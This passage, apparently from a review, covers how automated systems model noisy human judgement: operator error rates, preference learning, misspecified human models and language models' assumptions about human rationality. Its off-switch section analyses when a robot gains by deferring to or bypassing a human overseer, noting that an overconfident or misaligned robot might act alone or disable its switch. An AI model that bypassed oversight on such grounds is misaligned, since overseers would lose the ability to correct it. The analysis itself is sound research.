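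With the controller, the operator had a false-alarm rate of 5% and missed 12% of targets, compared with 35% and 17% on first views alone. But the controller gave her a second, usually better, view of 12 of the 20 objects in each run, which would have helped almost anyone. A fairer comparison would be with a simple rule of revisiting the 12 objects with the worst views, because that rule needs no measurements of the operator.

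When two other members of the team used the controller while it was still set to the first operator's error rates, their accuracy rose by at least 14 percentage points. The three people may have made similar errors, in which case a standard operator model might be good enough, or the second views may have helped so much that the details of the model hardly mattered.

### When measured error rates are enough

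None of these designs requires an explanation of how people think. Kaza and colleagues point out that their program requires only the operator's hit and false-alarm rates at each load. Park (2011), in *Bounding Procedures for Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, similarly treats the operator of a patrol drone as a fallible sensor whose error rates depend on how long the drone stays near an alert. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a drone planner with a more detailed model of the operator, whose accuracy depends on proficiency, workload and fatigue, but these are also represented as probabilities.

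A system needs only probabilities to decide when to rely on someone, because the expected loss from relying on her depends only on how often she gives each answer in each true state. Suppose one operator applies a perfect rule but randomly flips 10% of the answers, while another consistently applies a flawed rule that is wrong on 10% of targets and 10% of non-targets. If the system has no other information about which cases each operator gets wrong, it should treat their answers the same way. So if a system improves by modelling error rates, that is not evidence that people's errors are random.

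However, the two operators may differ once the system combines their answers with other evidence. If five people follow the same flawed rule on the same information, they will all make the same mistakes. In the earlier example with an average match value of 0.625, each person was right 60% of the time, and a fusion centre with K at 1 should have been wrong in 19.3% of cases. If the five people always agree, the centre will be wrong in 40% of cases, twice as often as a program that always says yes. The individual error rates are correct in both situations, but the flip model assumes that people's errors are independent.

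The radar study depends on a similar assumption. Its formula treats the operator's evidence as independent of the program's once the true label is known. But in the second experiment, the program's decision tree was a simplified version of the operator's, so both used some of the same information. An object that misled the program could also have been more likely to mislead the operator. The participants' overall error rates were similar to those in the first experiment, which is reassuring but does not show that they were equally accurate on every kind of object that was difficult for the program.

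Error rates can also change when the task changes. Factories commonly inspect products a second time to catch defects that the first inspection missed. *Pairing human and machine-vision in industrial inspection tasks* (1993) notes that a "fault rate effect" limits the benefit, because inspectors detect a smaller share of defects when defects are rare. Suppose an inspector catches 90% of defects the first time but only 70% of those that remain. A designer who assumed 90% both times would expect 1% of defects to get through, but 3% would.

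This can happen without inspectors becoming careless or noisy. For example, an inspector with a sensitivity of 2 might catch 84% of defects and wrongly reject 16% of good items when half the items are defective. If only one item in ten is defective and both kinds of error are equally serious, she should require stronger evidence to reject an item. With the best threshold, she would catch only 46% of defects but wrongly reject just 1.8% of good items. A designer could predict this change using a model with separate values for her sensitivity and threshold, but not from a confusion matrix for the first batch. Some theory of the person is therefore useful when the designer expects conditions to change.

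An inspector's error rates may vary even when the task stays the same. *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy*, a paper on where to place inspectors along a production line, distinguishes "predictable" inspectors, whose error rates are known and constant, from "erratic" ones, whose performance is a random variable. A designer planning for an erratic inspector needs to know both the average error rates and how much they vary.

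### Guiding an operator or directing her

People may also change their behaviour because of the system that models them. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) observed this in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation* when they tried to improve how an operator divides her attention among several robots. The operator had eight minutes to send simulated robots into a building, collect as many of 22 tokens as possible and get the robots out again, working with only one robot at a time. To pick up a token, she had to find a named city on a map, a stand-in for examining images from a real robot. Her score was the number of tokens collected minus the number of robots left inside.

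In the first study, 16 people managed teams of two, four, six and eight robots. Scores were highest with four to six robots. With eight, people tended to send too many into the building and then ran out of time to bring them back. They could have avoided this by leaving two robots idle, but only three did.

Crandall and colleagues used the data to build a simulation with four parts. Three describe what happens to a robot while the operator works with it, what happens while she neglects it, and how long she takes to switch to another. The fourth is the probability that she chooses each robot next. The researchers kept the first three parts fixed and searched for a better way to choose robots. Their best plan gave an order of priority for each minute of the mission, and the simulation predicted that people with eight robots would score almost three points more if they followed it.

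Twelve new people then tried three versions of the system. One let the operator choose the robot, another highlighted the robots the plan recommended, and the third chose for the operator.

| Version | Share of choices that agreed with the plan |
|---|---|
| Operator chooses | About 50% |
| System recommends | About 60% |
| System chooses | More than 95% |

Scores did not rise when the system made people follow the plan. They were slightly lower than in the other two versions, though the differences were not statistically significant. An analyst who trusted the plan could still have concluded that people left to themselves were very noisy, because random choices would have agreed with it about 30% of the time.

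The simulation's predictions were inaccurate for two reasons. A computer upgrade had made the mouse wheel more sensitive, which cut the average time for a map search from 20 seconds to 15. Crandall and colleagues corrected for this, but the simulation still predicted too many tokens when the system chose the robots. People were spending 1.6 seconds longer on each interaction than in the first study, partly because they had to work out what was happening to a robot they had not chosen. When the researchers put the longer times into the simulation, its predictions matched the results well.

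The plan was optimal for operators who would work just as fast when someone else chose their next task, but real operators were slower. Much of their disagreement with the plan may therefore reflect a fault in the reference rule rather than noise. Crandall and colleagues also could not see why it would help to prioritize rerouting robots already inside the building over sending in new ones, as the plan did in the first minute.

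The paper concludes that such models should guide an operator's attention, not dictate it. Eight of the 12 participants liked the version with recommendations best, and some said it drew their attention to robots they would have missed. Eight liked the automatic version least, although participants rated their workload lower with it.

The scores give little reason to prefer guidance, because none of the three versions was clearly better. The test was also not very sensitive. Everyone used all three versions, but the reported analysis appears to treat the 36 missions as coming from 36 different people, so differences in skill could have hidden a modest effect. The main argument for guidance is that an operator can ignore a bad recommendation. She can do that only if she recognises it as bad, and the participants who used the recommendations did not score significantly higher with them than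 without.

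## Noisy human choices in the training and oversight of AI

A designer can measure a radar operator's error rates and allow for them, because each of her labels is right or wrong. An AI system that has to learn what people want has no correct answers to check their choices against. When someone picks one chatbot reply over another, her choice may show what she wants, or it may be a mistake. The system can learn from her choices only if its designer assumes something about how she makes them.

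### Learning what people want from their choices

A person can give an AI system evidence of her preferences by picking the better of two outputs. She can also demonstrate a task, for example by driving a car while the system records her, or correct the system as it works. If she pushes a robot arm away from the edge of a table, the system can treat the new path as one she chose over the old one. In each case, the system searches for a reward function, which gives every outcome a score, that makes her choices likely.

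Most such methods assume logit choice, with the difference in reward between two options replacing the strength of the evidence. The slope β again sets how sensitive she is to that difference. When she demonstrates a task, she takes each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the total reward she can expect after taking it. Researchers call such a person noisily rational or Boltzmann-rational.

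If a model assumes that a person is perfectly rational, a single mistake rules out her true preferences. Under logit choice, a mistake is only weak evidence against them. The logit formula is also smooth, so a computer can improve its estimate of the rewards in small steps.

Noise can even be useful. A perfectly rational person who prefers tea to coffee always picks tea, however slight or strong her preference. A logit chooser picks tea more often the more she prefers it, so her choices also show the strength of her preference. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that in some simple two-option problems, a logit chooser's probabilities reveal her rewards completely, while a perfectly rational person's choices reveal nothing about them.

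### The wrong amount of noise

Suppose someone prefers either tea or coffee by one unit, and a system initially treats the two possibilities as equally likely. If her slope is 0.5, she picks her favourite 62% of the time, so after one choice the system should assign a 62% probability to the chosen drink being her favourite. If it assumes a slope of 3, it will assign a 95% probability, even though she picks the drink she likes less 38% of the time.

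Assuming too much noise wastes data. If her slope is 3 but the system assumes 0.5, it needs six choices of the same drink to reach 95% confidence, when one would have been enough.

The wrong slope does less harm when the system has many comparisons from one person. Someone who picks A over B 73% of the time has log-odds of 1 in favour of A. A system that assumes a slope of 1 infers a reward difference of 1, and one that assumes a slope of 2 infers a difference of 0.5, but both rank A above B.

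The size of the difference matters when the system combines choices from people with different amounts of noise. Suppose careful raters, with a slope of 2, compare replies for accuracy, while hurried raters, with a slope of 0.5, compare them for politeness. If the typical difference is worth one unit in both cases, the careful raters pick the more accurate reply 88% of the time, and the hurried raters pick the more polite one 62% of the time. A system that assumes a slope of 1 for everyone infers differences of 2 and 0.5, so it treats accuracy as four times as important as politeness, although they are equally important.

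A separate slope for each rater would solve this problem, but only if the designer can estimate the slopes. To do so, she could give both groups some of the same pairs. If the raters have the same preferences, the careful group's log-odds on those pairs will be four times as large as the other group's.

Raters with different preferences can look noisy even when each one is consistent. Suppose 70% of raters always prefer the shorter reply and 30% always prefer the longer one. The shorter reply wins 70% of comparisons, as it would if every rater chose it at random 70% of the time. Showing each rater the same pair again distinguishes the two cases, because raters with fixed tastes always repeat their answer, while random raters repeat it only 58% of the time. Measuring agreement between different raters doesn't help, because it is 58% in both cases. The designer could offer two versions of the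 chatbot if tastes differ, but a second version would be pointless if the raters are only noisy.

### When the errors are systematic

No value of β makes the logit model suitable for someone who consistently errs in the same direction. Chan and colleagues give the example of a short-sighted traveller on a small grid, with a large reward far away at the top and a smaller one near the bottom. She looks only a few steps ahead, so she sees only the smaller reward and walks towards it. A system that assumes logit choice infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one, and more journeys of the same kind strengthen that inference.

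Chan and colleagues tested eight departures from rationality, including logit noise, short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They used simulated people because researchers cannot choose how a real person will be irrational or check what her true rewards are. In one set of tests, each simulated person moved among ten states with two possible actions in each, and the system had to infer which of 64 reward functions she had. The researchers scored the system by the probability it assigned to the true reward function.

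When the system wrongly assumed logit choice, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the person and kept its initial beliefs. It usually did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it got the bias's strength wrong. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another also did less harm than assuming logit choice.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the logit model, because Chan and colleagues fixed its slope at 10. With a slope of zero, the model treats every choice as random, so the system keeps its initial beliefs. A designer who tuned the slope could therefore always do at least that well. The damage came partly from assuming too little noise and partly from assuming the wrong kind of error.

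The study's more surprising result is that a biased person can reveal more about what she wants than a rational one if the system knows her bias. In a driving simulation, the system had to infer which of four reward functions a driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their reward function, and the system gave the correct one an average probability of 25%, no better than a guess. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake, and the average probability rose to 50%. Both averages are geometric means calculated from the published scores.

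In the tests with ten states, every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses was more informative than perfect rationality at one or more strengths. But the researchers chose the best strength of each bias after seeing the results, and many other strengths were less informative. The benefit also depends on the system having a correct model of the person's bias, which is difficult to obtain for real people.

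### How accurate the model of the person has to be

No model of a person will be perfect, so designers need to know how much harm a small error can do. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) find that the harm can be severe in the worst case but is more limited in ordinary cases. They measure the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model gives every action its true probability and grows as the model's probabilities move further from the true ones.

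In the worst case, an arbitrarily small divergence between the model and a person's actual behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof applies to continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. It constructs a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except for a tendency to choose the precise actions in the data. Real people are unlikely to deviate from the model in this way.

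The hopeful result requires the log-probability of each action to be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, θ. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action more attractive again. Under this condition,

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where c measures how sharply the log-probabilities curve as the rewards change. If people behave in much the same way whatever they want, c is small and the guarantee is weak. The left-hand side is a squared error, so halving the limit on the error itself requires reducing the divergence to a quarter.

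The guarantee can also be too loose to use. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on the divergence when a person is more short-sighted than the model assumes. With two possible actions and rewards of at most 1, the limit is 360 if the person values each future step at 90% of the one before and the model assumes 99%. For comparison, a model that gives an action a 95% probability when the person takes it half the time has a divergence of only 0.83.

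Their experiments are more informative about ordinary errors. The researchers simulated people who misunderstood the controls in small navigation problems and a spacecraft-landing game. They also simulated people who did not look far enough ahead in the navigation problems, and people who were still learning in the landing game. Small errors in the model of human behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward.

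Hong and colleagues then recorded ten real people playing the landing game. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then moved the assumed model gradually from near-optimal play towards the imitation. The estimate of where the players wanted to land improved steadily, with no sudden failures.

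The players' common mistake is a systematic deviation, but the program learned to imitate all ten players pooled together. If one player always turned left at some point and another always turned right, the program would learn to choose between left and right at random. The test therefore shows that a better model of the pooled players helps, but not how well the method would infer what any one player wanted.

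The two studies are compatible. Chan and colleagues examined what happens when the model of the person is badly wrong. Hong and colleagues showed that inference usually improves as the model gets closer to the truth, though a designer still has to know which changes would bring it closer.

### Can behaviour separate preferences from mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a person's preferences can never be inferred from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases. A system observes only the actions, and many pairs of reward function and planner produce the same actions.

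Suppose a doctor orders a second scan for every patient. A sensible explanation is that she wants to find tumours and overestimates how much another scan helps. She might instead want second scans for their own sake and pursue them perfectly. She might want nothing and order scans out of habit. She might even want tumours to go unnoticed, but consistently choose actions that work against that goal. All four explanations can predict the same behaviour for every possible patient.

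When theories fit equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner. A program in which a person wants exactly what she does needs only a description of her behaviour and a short extra instruction. The sensible explanation also has to specify how strong each of her biases is. A program that reverses both her wants and her planning is hardly longer than the sensible one, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from their opposites.

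One weakness of the argument is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but they have no agreed definition of a reasonable one. Their arguments that the sensible explanation must be complicated are also informal, and they label the claim a conjecture. The problem of reversed goals doesn't depend on that conjecture.

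More data would not help, because the argument holds even if the system can predict what the person would do in every situation. Giving her the same case repeatedly can separate noise from a fixed rule, but it cannot show whether the rule reflects what she wants or a mistake she always makes.

One possible reply is that apparent mistakes are often the best use of limited time and mental effort, so a theory of those limits could identify the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that this is extremely difficult in practice and assumes people have roughly the same goals as evolution. Another reply is to learn the biases from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, but Chan and colleagues say the benefit was very limited and report that Shah's team blamed the brittleness of their deep-learning model. Hong and colleagues cite the same work for the conclusion that biases are hard to learn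 without prior knowledge of them.

People can judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few will be enough for a machine to infer the rest. Asking people what they want also requires such an assumption, because speech is behaviour too, and the listener has to assume that most people are trying to tell the truth.

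The logit model makes the normative assumption that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This rules out the perverse doctor and the doctor who wants nothing, but it rules out the doctor who wants second scans for their own sake only if the designer also limits the possible rewards, for example to patients' health. Reward learning is therefore still possible despite the identifiability argument, but the designer has to supply and defend assumptions that no amount of behavioural data can test.

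### When a machine should let a person stop it

A system trained to learn what someone wants may still get it wrong, so its designer may want a person to be able to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The robot has an incentive to wait if it is uncertain what the human wants and the human is reasonably rational.

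A simplified version shows how much the human's accuracy matters. Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability q and −1 otherwise, and the overseer judges it correctly with probability p. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts without asking, its average payoff is

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

If it defers, the overseer allows a good action with probability p and a bad one with probability 1 − p, so the average payoff is

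pq − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − 1

When the probability q that the action is good is at least one half, deferring is better than acting only if the probability p that the overseer is right is greater than q. For example, if the action has an 80% chance of being good, acting is worth 0.6. Deferring is worth 0.7 if the overseer is right 90% of the time, but 0.5 if the overseer is right 70% of the time.

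This is the Chair-Varshney rule with one source. The robot's estimate is the prior, with a weight of ln[q / (1 − q)], and the overseer's veto has a weight of ln[p / (1 − p)]. Deferring helps only if the veto outweighs the prior.

The full game gives similar results. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a robot has less incentive to let a human switch it off if it is very certain what she wants and knows that she is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is only partly rational, the robot will leave its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain. In the simplified game, a robot with q equal to 1 never gains by deferring.

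An overseer's accuracy may vary from case to case. Suppose q is 0.8, half the cases are routine and half unusual, and she is right on 90% of the routine ones and 60% of the unusual ones. A robot given only her average accuracy, 75%, would never defer and would get 0.6. A robot that could distinguish the cases would defer on the routine ones and get 0.65 on average. But it would act alone on the unusual cases, where its own estimate may also be least reliable.

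The value of deferring also depends on which mistakes the overseer makes. Suppose half the actions are worth +1 or −1 and the other half +5 or −5, with q still 0.8. Acting alone is then worth 1.8 on average. Deferring is worth 1.65 if the overseer is right 75% of the time at both stakes, but 1.95 if she is right on 60% of the small decisions and 90% of the large ones, which gives the same average accuracy. Under logit choice, she follows the second pattern, making fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A designer who modelled her with a single flip rate would wrongly conclude that the robot should ignore her.

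The result assumes that the robot's estimate of q is correct. Suppose it estimates q at 0.95 when the true value is 0.7. With an overseer who is right 90% of the time, the robot will act alone and get 0.4, although deferring would be worth 0.6. A robot can become overconfident in this way if it learns from human choices while assuming they are less noisy than they are. Forcing the robot to defer would gain 0.2 here and lose only 0.05 if q really were 0.95, which is a good argument for forced deference when the designer cannot check the robot's confidence.

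The simplified game also assumes that a bad action does as much harm as a good one does good. If q is 0.95 but a bad action does 10 times as much harm as a good one does good, the robot should defer to any overseer who is right more than about 66% of the time. The game further assumes that asking the overseer has no downside, that she is equally accurate on good and bad actions, and that the robot's goals match hers. A robot with different goals might disable the switch even if her judgement were perfect.

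### What language models assume about people

A chatbot that gives advice or simulates customers also needs some model of how people choose, even if it is only implicit. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five language models from 2024 to predict which of two gambles people would choose in 9,831 problems. For each problem, at least 15 people had made the choice five times each.

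When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with a rule of always choosing the gamble with the higher expected value, or average winnings. People's actual choices correlated with the rule at 0.48. Because each answer is one of two options, these correlations imply that GPT-4o predicted the choice with the higher expected value on 97% of problems. People seem to have favoured it on about 74%, if the 0.48 refers to the majority's choice on each problem, as the reported errors suggest.

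Random slips cannot easily explain why most answers went against expected value on a quarter of problems. With 75 or more answers to each problem, slips would rarely change which gamble the majority favoured unless the two gambles were close. Most of the departure from expected value is therefore probably systematic. It need not be irrational, because someone who dislikes risk can reasonably accept lower average winnings in return for a safer gamble.

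When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it also left out the variation between answers, giving the same prediction every time as if everyone would choose alike. Its mean squared error in predicting the share of people who chose each gamble was 0.16. The published figures imply that predicting an even split on every problem would have reduced the error to about 0.05, although that would not identify the more popular gamble. GPT-4o's predictions did have a correlation of 0.61 with people's choices. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

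In a second test, the models had to infer preferences from choices. They compared 47 decisions, such as taking one sweet instead of two others, and judged which showed a stronger liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking and at 0.95 with a rational model's. People also interpret each other's choices as rational, so a chatbot that makes the same assumption may seem to understand people well even when it predicts their choices badly.

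*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that models simulating people in business experiments were closer to optimal decisions on average than the people were. But in one forecasting task, the models reacted less to new information than people did, whether people overreacted or slightly underreacted. When people underreacted, the models were further from the optimum than people were. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) found that reasoning models matched people's judgements of games better than other models did, but that it was hard to make GPT-5 imitate a novice.

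The closest newer test of predictions about people is a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to get nearest to a fixed fraction of the average. If the fraction is two-thirds and the average will be 36, the best number is 24. Perfectly rational players who expected the same of each other would all pick 0. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that AI models often lost because they expected their human opponents to be more logical than they were. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* reports that the models included GPT-4o from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025.

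Tests of more recent models mostly concern the choices they make themselves. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that letting models reason before they answered moved them towards maximising expected value. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) offered models a gamble or a sure amount:

| Model | Chose the gamble when its expected value was higher | Chose it when its expected value was lower |
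|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 11% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 3% |

Given these figures, the newer models are poor stand-ins for people in experiments where researchers simply ask the models to choose. But a model that chooses this way might still correctly predict that people won't, so the figures do not show that the newer models misjudge people.

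A choice that departs from expected value may still come from a sensible calculation. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes a fund with an even chance of growing by 12% or 2% a year, which averages 7%. GPT-5.6 calculated the fund's expected value after ten years as about 2.16 times the original sum, whereas steady growth of 7% would give 1.97 times. An analyst who used the yearly average as the reference rule could count a choice based on the better calculation as a mistake.

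Newer models are not consistently rational in other kinds of choice either. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models a choice between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product when the question described the purchase in terms such as a treat or an upgrade rather than as routine. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably reduce the effect. Sun and colleagues turned off random word selection for most of the models, so little of the variation was noise. An analyst who recorded only the products and prices would still have seen different choices between the same two products.
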